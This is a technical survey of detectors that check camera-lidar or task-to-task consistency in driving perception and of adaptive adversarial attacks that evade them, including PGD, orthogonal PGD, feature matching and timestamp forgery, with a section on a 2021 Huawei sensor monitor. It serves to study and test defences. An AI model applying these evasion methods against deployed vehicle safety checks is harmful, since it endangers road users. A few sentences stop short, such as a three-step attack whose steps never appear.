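# Learned detectors of sensor and task mismatch in driving perception, and attacks on them

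## Background: cameras, lidar, adversarial inputs and how a detector is scored

A mismatch detector scores the agreement between two views of the same scene, or between two outputs computed from it, and raises an alarm when agreement is too low. In automated driving, it may compare a camera image with a laser scan, or the outputs of two neural networks that read the same image. Researchers have proposed these detectors as a defence against adversarial inputs, which are images, objects or signals designed to make a neural network give a wrong answer. The researchers hope that an attacker who corrupts one view or output will leave the other intact, so that the two no longer agree. However, most of these detectors contain neural networks or work from the outputs of neural networks, which attackers know how to fool.

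### What the two sensors record

A camera records light on a flat grid of pixels. Each pixel of an ordinary colour image holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, which range from 0 to 255 in the common 8-bit format. The image contains detailed texture and colour but no direct measurement of distance.

A lidar measures distance by firing infrared laser pulses and timing their echoes (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*). An echo that returns after a time t comes from a surface at distance ct/2, where c is the speed of light, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds means a surface about 30 metres away. Pulses at many vertical and horizontal angles give a point cloud, a list of points with three coordinates and a reflection strength each. *Vision meets Robotics* (Geiger, Lenz and colleagues) describes a 64-beam lidar that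 makes ten scans a second, with about 120,000 points in each. The processed camera images have about half a million pixels. Even if every lidar point landed inside the image, fewer than one pixel in four would have a measured distance, and most points fall outside it because the lidar scans the full circle around the car.

To compare the two sensors, a system has to know which pixel a lidar point belongs to. That takes two kinds of calibration. One gives the position and orientation of the lidar relative to the camera, as a rotation R and a shift s. The other describes the camera itself, through its focal lengths f₁ and f₂ and its image centre (c₁, c₂), all in pixels. A lidar point p then reaches the image in two steps:

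(x, y, z) = R p + s

u = f₁ · x/z + c₁,  v = f₂ · y/z + c₂

Here x points to the right of the camera, y down and z forward, while u and v are the column and row of the pixel. Dividing by z makes distant things appear smaller. For example, a hypothetical camera with both focal lengths at 700 pixels and its centre at (600, 180) would place a point 20 metres ahead, 2 metres to the right and 1 metre down at column 670, row 215. If the camera were turned sideways by one degree from its calibrated position, points near the centre would land about 12 pixels off, enough to move a distant pedestrian's points onto the wall behind.

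The transform from lidar to camera also depends on time, because the car moves between a scan and an exposure. Burnett, Yoon and colleagues (2022), who recorded the *Boreas* dataset on a repeated route in Toronto, therefore compute this transform from the lidar's pose at the time of the scan and the camera's pose at the time of the image. This corrects for the car's own motion but not for the motion of other road users. An oncoming car with a closing speed of 20 metres a second gets a metre closer in 50 milliseconds. Geiger and colleagues keep the time gap small by having the rotating lidar trigger the cameras when it faces forward.

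### What the networks compute

Object detection gives a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "car" and a confidence score. A box may be a rectangle in the image or a cuboid in space with a position, a size and a heading. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, such as road, sky or person. Instance segmentation separates individual objects, so two adjacent cars get two masks. Depth estimation gives a distance for every pixel, and a network can learn to estimate these distances from a single image.

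Researchers often compare two regions, such as a predicted box and a true one, by intersection over union, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for regions that do not overlap.

Networks also compute embeddings. An embedding is a vector that a network derives from an input so that similar contents get nearby vectors. If one network turns images into vectors and another turns point clouds into vectors of the same length, training can pull together the vectors of an image and a scan from the same moment and push apart those from different moments. This is contrastive learning. A usual measure of closeness is the cosine similarity of two vectors a and b,

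cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Four datasets supply most of the material for such work:

- KITTI, which Geiger and colleagues recorded in and around Karlsruhe, has six hours of driving with four cameras and a lidar.
- nuScenes, by Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore, with six cameras, five radars and a lidar.
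- Cityscapes, by Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), has stereo camera images from 50 cities, 5,000 of them with fine pixel-by-pixel labels.
- BDD100K, by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018), has 100,000 driving videos from the United States and labels for ten tasks.

Only KITTI and nuScenes contain lidar scans, so a test that compares camera data with lidar data has to use one of them or a similar dataset.

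### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen by optimisation, that makes a neural network give a wrong output. The change can be too small for a person to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker's problem in a form that later work has largely kept. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that measures how wrong a network with parameters θ is on input x with correct output y. Training changes θ to make the loss small. The attacker leaves θ alone and looks for a perturbation δ that makes the loss large:

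maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The bound ε is the perturbation size. Projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks this problem in small steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The sign of the gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. This sign sets the direction of each step, and α sets its length. The projection Π then moves any value outside the allowed range back to its nearest edge. With ε = 16 and α = 2, a pixel value of 100 can rise to 116 in eight steps. A ninth step would raise it to 118, but the projection returns it to 116.

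Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from classifiers of small images, which are very different from driving networks, but *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) now calls PGD "the standard benchmark attack for evaluating adversarial defences".

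What PGD tests depends on the loss that the attacker gives it. An attack that maximises only the loss of an object detector ignores any mismatch detector standing beside it. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account, for instance by maximising

L(θ, x′, y) − λ · M(x′),

where M(x′) is the mismatch score for the altered input x′ and λ sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. When the perturbation has to fool two or more networks at once, this is a joint attack. A white-box attacker knows all the parameters and can compute both gradients exactly; a gray-box attacker knows only the design. Sometimes M has no usable gradient, because it counts matching objects or picks the most probable class at each pixel. The attacker then optimises a substitute loss, a smooth quantity that tends to fall when M falls.

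### Three ways in

Attackers can change the data, the scene or the clock, and each route requires different access.

Changing the data means altering pixel values or lidar points after the sensor has recorded them. Nearly all experiments with PGD work this way. On the road, an attacker would need access to the data between the sensor and the network. This is plausible, since *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey by Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), lists a 2024 attack that intercepts camera data before the operating system has processed it.

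Other attackers change what the car's sensors pick up without tampering with its computers. They can use a sticker on a sign, a specially shaped object, or laser pulses that the lidar records as an obstacle, which is a form of spoofing. These attacks must be physically realizable. A sticker can change its patch of the image by any amount, but real materials have to produce the effect, and it has to work at different distances and angles and in different light.

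The third route alters timestamps and leaves every pixel and lidar point unchanged. A driving system that combines camera and lidar commonly pairs each image with the scan whose timestamp is closest, provided the gap is within some tolerance. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that forge these timestamps. In one example, a scan taken at 163 milliseconds is stamped 183, so the system pairs it with a later image whose timestamp matches the forged one. The perturbation size ε does not apply to such an attack, and a defence that looks only for strange pixels will not detect it.

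### Two families of check

One family of detectors compares sensors with each other. AION, which Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2026) present in *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, uses trained networks to turn recent images and scans into embeddings. It then compares the embeddings by a fixed rule, taking cosine similarities and running a classical algorithm that finds the best alignment between two sequences. *Cal or No Cal?* (2025) uses a learned comparison, with networks that extract features from camera and lidar data and classify the pair as calibrated or miscalibrated. A mismatch alarm need not mean an attack, and this detector is intended to catch innocent faults such as a sensor that has shifted.

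The other family compares the outputs of different tasks and needs only one camera image. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a single network with two output branches to produce a depth map and a segmentation. A fixed rule then extracts edges from both outputs and from the image, and measures how well the edges coincide. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) uses separate networks for object detection and instance segmentation. Its fixed rule counts a pair of objects as consistent if their positions overlap enough and their labels match.

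A check on a single image can also be learned end to end. In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) test whether each detected object suits its surroundings. They train an auto-encoder for each class on descriptions of how objects of that class normally fit into a scene. An auto-encoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. If the object detector mislabels a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the auto-encoder for speed limit signs should rebuild the description badly, and a large error raises the alarm.

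A fixed rule has no parameters for an attacker to exploit, but it inherits any errors in the networks' outputs. In a task-against-task check, both outputs depend on the same pixels, so one perturbation reaches both networks. A check between a camera and a lidar involves two physical channels, but if it compares embeddings, an attacker may only need to alter the image until its embedding is close to that of an unaltered lidar scan.

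### Setting a threshold and scoring the result

A mismatch detector outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it raises an alarm. Klingner and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images, so they need no examples of attacks. Their score measures agreement, so a low value raises the alarm. In the invented scores below, however, a higher number means more mismatch.

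| Frames | Alarm scores |
|---|---|
| 20 clean | fifteen between 0.12 and 0.20, then 0.22, 0.25, 0.31, 0.40, 0.60 |
| 5 attacked, check ignored | 0.28, 0.35, 0.55, 0.72, 0.90 |
| 5 attacked, adaptive | 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.24, 0.28 |

Five per cent of 20 clean frames is one frame, so the designer raises an alarm at any score above 0.40. Only one clean frame, which scores 0.60, then causes a false alarm. Three of the five frames from the attacker who ignored the check score above 0.40, so the detection rate at 5% false alarms is 60%. The 5% rate is convenient for comparing detectors, but a car that processes ten frames a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average, so it is a poor setting for the road unless something filters the alarms afterwards.

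The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random attacked frame scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting half. Five attacked frames and 20 clean ones make 100 pairs. The attacked frame at 0.28 scores higher than 17 clean frames, the one at 0.35 higher than 18, the one at 0.55 higher than 19, and the last two higher than all 20. The attacked frame scores higher in 94 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.94. A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss two in five attacks at the threshold its designer chose.

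Suppose an adaptive attacker also pushes the alarm score down. Three of the five attacked frames now score below every clean frame, and the other two score above 16 and 17 clean frames. The AUROC is 33/100, or 0.33, and the detection rate is zero. Chance would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a lower value means that attacked frames tend to score lower than clean ones. The designer could add an alarm for suspiciously good agreement, but an attacker with this much control over the score could aim for the middle of the clean range instead.

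The two calculations used the same clean frames and threshold and differed only in the attack. A detection rate or an AUROC therefore means little unless the attack is specified. Detectors of adversarial images in general have a history of failing once attackers take them into account.

### Two questions for each detector

If a perturbation computed against an object detector also corrupts the network used to check it, the two are less independent than they look. The check can still work, because the two networks may err in different ways and so disagree. Chen and colleagues accept a pair of weak networks for this reason, as long as an attack leaves their outputs inconsistent.

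To defeat both the guarded network and the alarm, an attacker needs a single altered input x′, within the allowed changes, that makes the guarded network wrong and keeps the alarm score M(x′) below the threshold. Such an input may be easier to find if the two networks share a weakness, but an attacker who optimises against both together may find one even if they have little in common. A perturbation that works on stored images may still be impossible to produce with real objects or signals on a road.

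## How detectors of adversarial images failed in image classification

Much of the early work on detecting adversarial inputs concerned image classifiers, which give a whole image a single label. Most of these detectors looked for signs of tampering in one image rather than comparing two views of a scene. As with mismatch detectors, an attacker who can compute the alarm score can try to lower it.

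### Ten detectors, three attackers

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated all ten detectors they took from seven recent papers. They worked mainly with two sets of small images, MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes). They considered three attackers: one who did not know the detector existed, a gray-box attacker who practised on a copy they had trained themselves, and a white-box attacker. Their attack searches for the smallest change to an image that produces a chosen wrong label, so a useful detector should force the attacker to make a much larger change. They measured the change by its L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

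Two of the detectors were networks trained to tell clean images from adversarial ones. On MNIST they caught 98.5% and 98% of attacks not designed to evade them. The white-box attacker evaded both every time, and the average distance from the original image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26 for the first and 2.31 for the second. Another detector read the classifier's inner layers and caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner then tested it with their stronger attack, still without trying to evade the detector. The best version they could train caught 81% of these attacks and raised false alarms on 28% of clean images. The white-box attacker evaded it with changes about a third larger, which were still invisible.

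Some detectors relied on incidental properties of the data. One used the finding that adversarial digits have unusual values along the directions in which clean images vary least. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the borders of MNIST images, which are almost always black in clean images and slightly lighter in adversarial ones. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. Another detector measured how close an image's internal features were to those of training images with the same label. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial images scored as more typical than their originals.

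The detector that was hardest to evade switches off random parts of the classifier, repeats the prediction many times and raises an alarm if the answers vary. Carlini and Wagner's first white-box attack failed, with 60% of its images still detected. The detector computes its score from probabilities that vary by several orders of magnitude, so no single weight could balance that score against the other terms in the attack's loss. They then replaced the score with the average classification loss over many randomly thinned copies of the network, since the answers do not vary if every copy gives the same wrong label. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it had to change the images about five times as much, but the changes were still imperceptible.

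Carlini and Wagner found that detectors that used another neural network to identify adversarial images were the least effective. This suggests that learned mismatch detectors may also perform poorly, although they compare two outputs rather than look for traces of tampering.

### Thirteen defences and the mistakes in their tests

Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share who did so rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen defences from leading conferences, some of them detectors and others classifiers meant to be harder to fool, and circumvented them all. Most of these defences had originally been tested against adaptive attacks, but the attacks were weak.

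Hidden gradients were a common fault. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, had already circumvented seven of nine defences from a single conference that owed their apparent strength to hidden gradients. Among the thirteen, one defence kept only the largest activations in each layer. Tiny changes to the image then made the loss jump, so the gradient at any one point was useless to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image. Accuracy under attack fell from the reported 13.1% to zero for the plain version, and from 50% to 0.16% for a version trained on attacked images. Another defence hid its gradients by accident, through a numerically unstable chain of logarithms and exponentials. Removing the chain and repeating the attack with different targets and starting points cut accuracy from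 57% to under 5%. A mismatch detector that counts matching objects can also look strong because its gradients are hidden.

Other tests used weak substitute losses. One defence had a separate detector for each class, and an image passed if the detector for its predicted class recognised it. The designers' attack raised the score of whichever wrong-class detector was most confident. This did not help if the classifier predicted a different class, for example if the attack targeted the cat detector while the classifier answered "dog". Tramèr and colleagues targeted each wrong class in turn, fooling the classifier first and then only the detector for that class. At 5% false alarms, their attack cut the share of images that the system handled safely from 30% to 11%. For a version that used the detectors themselves as the classifier, the share fell from 55% to 37%.

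Using too few attack steps can affect measured accuracy just as much. In its original evaluation, one group of networks trained to disagree about unlikely classes had 48% accuracy under a ten-step attack. Tripling the step size lowered this to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three repeats. A different kind of attack, repeated a few times, reduced it to zero.

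Two of the broken detectors are especially relevant to checks that compare outputs. One adds random noise to an image and raises an alarm if the class scores change too much. It detects ordinary PGD, which makes the classifier abnormally confident, and attacks that seek the smallest change, which produce images abnormally close to the boundary between classes. Tramèr and colleagues therefore picked a clean image of another class and adjusted the attacked image until its class scores matched those of the clean image. The detector's designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. This attack cut it to 17%, or 10% for a version with ten sources of noise, and averaging over the noise during the attack cut it to zero. This method, called feature matching, works well against detectors because any statistic they compute from the matched features will look natural.

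The other was a consistency check for speech recognition. It transcribes the first part of a recording and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. The attacker chooses a false phrase and pushes the full transcript towards it and the partial transcript towards its beginning. The two losses would have conflicted if the partial transcript had been aimed at whatever the full one currently contained. The attack succeeded every time, and the median change to the sound rose only from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536 levels. Both transcripts depended on the same recording, just as both outputs of a task-against-task check depend on the same image.

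### Evasion as a constrained problem

To evade a detector, an attacker has to find an altered input x′ that meets three conditions:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

f(x′) ≠ y

M(x′) < τ

Here f is the guarded network, y the correct output, M the alarm score and τ the threshold. The projection in PGD enforces the first condition. The other two involve neural networks and have no such simple projection, so attackers usually maximise the weighted sum of loss and alarm score introduced earlier, L(x′) − λM(x′).

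*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) explains why maximizing this sum often fails. The attack can increase the sum by making progress on a condition that the image already meets, at the expense of one that it does not, which the paper calls perturbation waste. Suppose a classifier with two classes errs when L exceeds 0.69, the threshold τ is 0.5 and λ is 1. An image with L = 0.9 and M = 0.45 fools the classifier and raises no alarm, and its sum is 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45. An image with L = 0.6 and M = 0.05 does not fool the classifier, but its sum is 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55, so the attack selects it over the first image.

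The choice of λ is also hard because the right value can change during the attack. Take an invented image with only two pixel values. Let a = (5, 0) be the direction that raises L fastest, and b = (−3, 4) the direction that lowers M fastest. They conflict, since a · b = −15. A step along a + λb makes progress on both only if

a · (a + λb) = 25 − 15λ > 0 and b · (a + λb) = −15 + 25λ > 0,

so λ has to lie between 0.6 and 1.67. If a became a thousand times shorter, the range would shrink to between 0.0006 and 0.00167. Such swings do happen: Tramèr and colleagues note that the gradient of a common classification loss can be as large as 1 for an unsure classifier and below 0.00001 for a confident one. And if a and λb point in opposite directions with equal length, they cancel out and the attack stalls, whether or not it has succeeded.

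Selective PGD drops the sum. If the classifier is still right, the attack takes a step along a. If the classifier is wrong, it takes a step along b. It never spends effort on a classifier that it has already fooled, but each step can undo part of the previous one. Orthogonal PGD (O-PGD) first removes from each step the part that would affect the other goal:

a′ = a − ((a · b)/(b · b)) b = (5, 0) + 0.6 · (−3, 4) = (3.2, 2.4)

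b′ = b − ((a · b)/(a · a)) a = (−3, 4) + 0.6 · (5, 0) = (0, 4)

Now a′ · b = −9.6 + 9.6 = 0, so a small step along a′ raises L and leaves M almost unchanged. For steps of one tenth of each vector, and treating both functions as straight slopes, the effects are:

| Step | Change in L | Change in M |
|---|---|---|
| Selective, along a | +2.5 | +1.5 |
| Selective, along b | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Orthogonal, along a′ | +1.6 | 0 |
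| Orthogonal, along b′ | 0 | −1.6 |

The two selective steps together gain 1 on each goal, and the two orthogonal steps gain 1.6. If a and b pointed in exactly opposite directions, the projection would leave no direction to step in, but that is unlikely in an image with thousands of pixel values. The steps follow the gradient itself because taking only its sign, as PGD often does, would generally make the step no longer orthogonal to the other gradient. The formula in the original paper, read in the usual way, only rescales the classifier's gradient, but the accompanying text makes clear that the result should be orthogonal to the other gradient.

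Bryniarski and colleagues tried O-PGD on four previously unbroken detectors, and selective PGD on three of them. One detector compares a classifier's predictions with those of a second network that reads a transformed version of the same image, so it is similar to a mismatch detector. The table gives the share of attacks that produced the wrong label the attacker chose without raising an alarm, at a 5% false-alarm rate and an ε of about 2.5.

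| Detector | Designers' own test | Selective PGD | O-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trapdoors that lure attackers | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Network reading inner layers | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Comparison of two networks | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Statistics of neighbouring pixels | 3% | not tried | 98.8% |

With ε at about 8, O-PGD succeeded every time against all four detectors. At the smaller ε, Selective PGD did much better on one detector, so neither method replaces the other. One of the four detectors counts differences between neighbouring pixels. This step has no usable gradient, so Bryniarski and colleagues used a smooth approximation of it. They attacked a simplified version of the detector that they had rebuilt themselves, so this result is less direct than the other three. O-PGD has also been tested on driving images, against the check that compares edges. ADC, an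 attack on an object detector and its learned consistency check, works in three steps.

### What makes an adaptive test convincing

No checklist can guarantee a good test. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe the items on their own list as "neither necessary nor sufficient". The failures above still suggest what a reader should look for:

- The attack targets the detector's actual score, or a substitute loss whose improvement really does bring evasion closer.
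- The testers add steps and random starting points until the results stop improving.
- The adaptive attack does clearly better than one that ignores the detector.
- When the attacker may change the image without limit, the attack always succeeds. If it does not, the attack itself is probably faulty. This was how Tramèr and colleagues first suspected the speech recognition test.
- At least one attack works without gradients, in case the defence hides them.
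- The results give the detection rate at a stated rate of false alarms, and an image counts as lost if any of the attacks succeeds on it.

### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Many researchers turned to detecting attacked images because it seemed easier than classifying them correctly. Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection's advantage is at most a factor of two in the perturbation size, if computing time does not matter.

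A detector is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it accepts x with the correct label y and, for every image within ε of x, either rejects the image or labels it y. Such a detector can be used to build a classifier. The classifier runs the detector on a possibly attacked image x̂ and returns the detector's label if x̂ is accepted. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label.

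Suppose the attacker moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. The search must find an image, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, so by the triangle inequality it is within ε of x. The detector can therefore only have accepted that image with the label y, so the classifier is right.

With ε = 8, for instance, an attacker might move a pixel value from 100 to 104. The search then tries values from 100 to 108 for that pixel. These include the clean value, and all are within 8 of it, where the detector is reliable. But the search is very slow, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and nine choices for each give about 10²⁹³¹ images to try. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector robust at ε, though this detector may reject more clean images.

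The theorem lets readers judge a claim without attacking the detector. They subtract the false alarm rate, the share of missed attacks and the ordinary error rate from 100%. The result is a lower bound on the implied robust accuracy at half the perturbation size, which they can compare with that of the best known classifiers. One detector for CIFAR-10 had 20% false alarms, 19% missed attacks and 5% errors at an L2 distance of 4. These figures imply a slow classifier with at least 56% accuracy at distance 2, where the best classifier that Tramèr knew of had 10%. The detector's designers had used an adaptive attack, but probably a poor one. Of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr checked this way, 12 implied a classifier far better than any known.

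This does not prove those 12 claims false, because slow robust classifiers might be easier to build than fast ones. Tramèr doubts that they are, since robust classifiers seem to be limited more by lack of data than by lack of computing power. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem well. The best guaranteed detector handled 37% of CIFAR-10 images safely at ε = 8, and the best guaranteed classifier handled 39% safely at ε = 4.

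The proof works only for distances that obey the triangle inequality. The usual measure of a sticker or patch is the number of adjacent pixels it changes. This measure does not obey the inequality, so the theorem does not settle how well detectors can do against patches.

### Detectors since 2025

Newer detectors are better but still don't stop a white-box attacker. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, leave a classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, on the same kind of images. Their method flags an image when the verifier gives the classifier's label a low probability, so it too compares two networks. The verifier's training includes attacks designed to fool both networks at once.

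At ε = 8, PGD attacks that fooled the classifier got past the verifier 57% of the time on CIFAR-10 and on a set of house-number images, and 51% of the time on a third set of photographs. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four older types of detector directly, 97% to 100% of the attacks got through. The verifier did better because it was trained on joint attacks. Without that training, 99.8% of attacks got past it on CIFAR-10. Even with it, about 95% got through on two of the three sets when the attacks were limited by L2 distance instead of by the change to each pixel.

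Tramèr's comparison makes their main result believable. On CIFAR-10, the verifier raised false alarms on about 5.6% of ordinary images and missed about 57.2% of attacks, and the classifier mislabeled 7% of ordinary images. These rates imply that a slow classifier exists with at least 30% accuracy at ε = 4, well below the roughly 79% that the best classifiers had reached by 2021.

Other recent detectors still rely on regularities in known attacks. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks often produce an unusually large jump between two neighbouring layers of a network. The jump exceeded the normal range for about 88% of attacked images and 4% of harmlessly altered ones. This is useful against attackers who do not know about the detector, but it does not rule out a joint attack that keeps the jumps small. Adaptive tests also do not always use the best available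 attack. For example, *USAD* (2026) tests a statistical detector by maximising the classifier's loss minus the detector's score, without weighting the two terms, which is equivalent to fixing λ at 1.

Results vary for adversarial patches, which are closer to the driving case. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks substantially bypass existing defences. Defences that have complex or random components, or that look for properties common to all patches, resist these attacks better. Randomness also helped defences in 2017, but Tramèr and colleagues showed that it can make a weak attack look less effective than it is. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines scalability, guarantees and practical robustness for deployed systems that handle several kinds of input.

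Thorough testing may become less laborious. Tramèr and colleagues insisted in 2020 that people have to design adaptive attacks by hand. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether language models can break published image defences on their own, and describes the task as hard but not intractable for the models of the time. Designers could use models that can do this to test a mismatch detector before release, and attackers could use them to break it afterwards.

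### When the detector also reads a lidar scan

All of the image detectors above used only data that the attacker could change. A check between camera and lidar may have an advantage if the attacker can alter the image x but not the lidar scan s. The last condition then becomes M(x′, s) < τ. The rest of this section is reasoning from the results above, not a published theorem.

An attacker who knows the scan s can still run O-PGD, because s is a constant in the alarm score and the score still has a gradient with respect to the image. But fewer images may meet the conditions. Against a detector that reads only the image, a natural target for feature matching is a clean image of something else. But if the fixed scan contains a car, a clean image of an empty road should raise the alarm. If M compared the two sensors perfectly, no image could hide the car without raising an alarm, however large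 ε was.

The attacker therefore has to exploit errors in M, for instance by making the object detector miss the car while the image's embedding stays close to that of the scan. The lidar also helps only with what it records. A scan looks much the same whether a traffic light is red or green, so an attack on the colour may not create a mismatch.

Tramèr's proof also applies to this case. Let the distance between two pairs of image and scan be the largest pixel change, plus 1,000 if the scans differ. This distance obeys the triangle inequality, and no attack with ε below 1,000 can change the scan. As before, a detector robust at ε then yields a slow classifier robust at ε/2, but this classifier also reads the lidar. It could be robust by relying on the scan and ignoring the camera. A high detection rate against attacks on the camera alone would therefore not imply a breakthrough in image classification,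 and a network that reads only the lidar would be a better comparison than the best image classifiers. The test with unlimited changes to the image is also less conclusive, because an attack may still fail due to a real contradiction between the sensors.

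## Matching camera pixels to lidar points: the Huawei sensor monitor of 2021

Comparing an image directly with a lidar scan requires judging whether a pixel and a lidar point show the same surface. Chen, Liu and Pei (2021), working at Huawei, trained a network to do this in *Cross-modal Matching CNN for Autonomous Driving Sensor Data Monitoring*. They mainly wanted to catch faults, such as a camera knocked out of position, a scan paired with the wrong image or a blurred picture. Their monitor runs alongside the perception system and alerts the module that fuses the sensor data, which can then change how it combines them. They mention attacks as another possible cause of a mismatch but did not test any.

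### From two sensors to one score

The network takes a colour image, a lidar scan and the calibration between the two sensors. It projects the lidar points onto the image and writes each point's distance at the pixel where it lands. Roughly 20,000 points of a KITTI scan fall inside the camera image. Chen, Liu and Pei shrink that image to 621 by 188 pixels, so only about one pixel in six of the resulting depth image has a distance.

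The colour image and the depth image then go through separate branches. Both copy the first convolution and the next two blocks of ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer image recognition network. The deeper layers of ResNet-18 summarise larger areas, which helps to recognise objects but loses the exact positions of their edges. Those positions change when a sensor is misaligned. Leaving out the deeper layers also saves computing time. The branches have nearly the same structure, but each learns its own weights because one processes colours and the other distances.

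Each branch produces a grid of embeddings. If Iₚ is the image embedding at grid position p and Lₚ is the lidar embedding there, their distance is

dₚ = ‖Iₚ − Lₚ‖.

Where no lidar point lands, there is nothing to compare. A mask Mₚ therefore equals 1 at positions with a lidar point and 0 elsewhere, and the monitor's score is the average distance over the positions that count:

D = Σ Mₚ dₚ / Σ Mₚ

A high D means that the sensors disagree. Training gives D this meaning through a masked contrastive loss,

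E = Σ Mₚ [ y dₚ² + (1 − y) max(m − dₚ, 0)² ] / Σ Mₚ,

where y is 1 for a matched pair of image and scan and 0 for a mismatched one. The margin m is the distance beyond which a mismatched pair no longer adds to the loss.

In a simple example, each embedding has two numbers and the margin is 4, the value that *Cal or No Cal?* uses with almost the same loss. A pixel on a car has the embedding (3, 1). In a matched pair, the lidar point on the same part of the car might have the embedding (3, 2). The distance between the embeddings is 1 and the loss is its square, 1² = 1, so training pulls them closer together. In a mismatched pair, a point from the road behind the car might land on the same pixel with the embedding (1, 1). The distance is 2 and the loss is (4 − 2)² = 4, so training pushes the embeddings apart until the distance is at least 4.

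Comparing the camera image and the lidar scan position by position forces the network to learn alignment. A loss on whole images would be easier to satisfy, because the network could learn that a tree-lined street goes with a scan full of trees. It would still accept the pair if the scan were shifted by half a metre.

### Training without real faults

Real sensor faults are too rare to supply enough training data. Correctly recorded pairs are plentiful, however, and need no human labels, so Chen, Liu and Pei spoiled some of them on purpose. Half of every training batch consisted of intact pairs. The other half had one of four artificial mismatches:

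- an image from the same drive but 2 to 10 frames away, which is 0.2 to 1 second at KITTI's frame rate;
- a calibration error of up to 0.5 metres and 5 degrees;
- a random image from elsewhere in the training set;
- lidar embeddings moved by 2 to 20 grid positions in random directions.

The first three change the input, while the last scrambles the embeddings and so produces errors that differ from place to place. After 30 of the 50 passes through the data, the training dropped the random images, which were too easy, and reduced the largest shifts, so the network had to learn from subtler errors.

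### How well the monitor finds faults

Chen, Liu and Pei used KITTI drives from one day, with 40 for training, two for validation and three for testing. Half of their test examples were intact. The others had a random fault of random severity: a timing error, a calibration error, a blurred image, extra lidar points scattered through the scan, or existing points moved by up to half a metre. Of these faults, only timing and calibration errors appeared in the training data.

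They scored the monitor by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are real faults, and recall is the share of faults that raise an alarm. The area summarises both over all thresholds. Since half the examples were faulty, guessing would score about 50 out of 100.

| Version of the network | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Early layers, loss on whole images | 87.1 |
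| Deeper layers, masked loss at each position | 86.8 |
| Early layers, loss at each position, no mask | 93.9 |
| Early layers, masked loss at each position | 98.1 |

Using deeper layers reduced performance as much as going back to a whole-image loss, which supports the argument that the task depends on spatial detail. The 98.1 is a good result, given that the network had never seen some of the faults. But it comes from only three drives and from artificial faults, and Chen, Liu and Pei do not report a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. They leave the choice of threshold to later tests of how much misalignment the fusion module can tolerate.

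They also proposed using D to measure the quality of a lidar scan when the image and the calibration are known to be good. They added noise to scans and compared the rise in D with the loss of accuracy of PointRCNN, a lidar object detector. The linear correlation was 0.843 and the rank correlation was 0.920. Two standard distances between point clouds had linear correlations of only 0.536 and 0.528. Both distances require the undamaged scan, which a car on the road does not have, and they took 16 and 21 seconds per scan on a graphics processor, compared with 3 milliseconds for the monitor.

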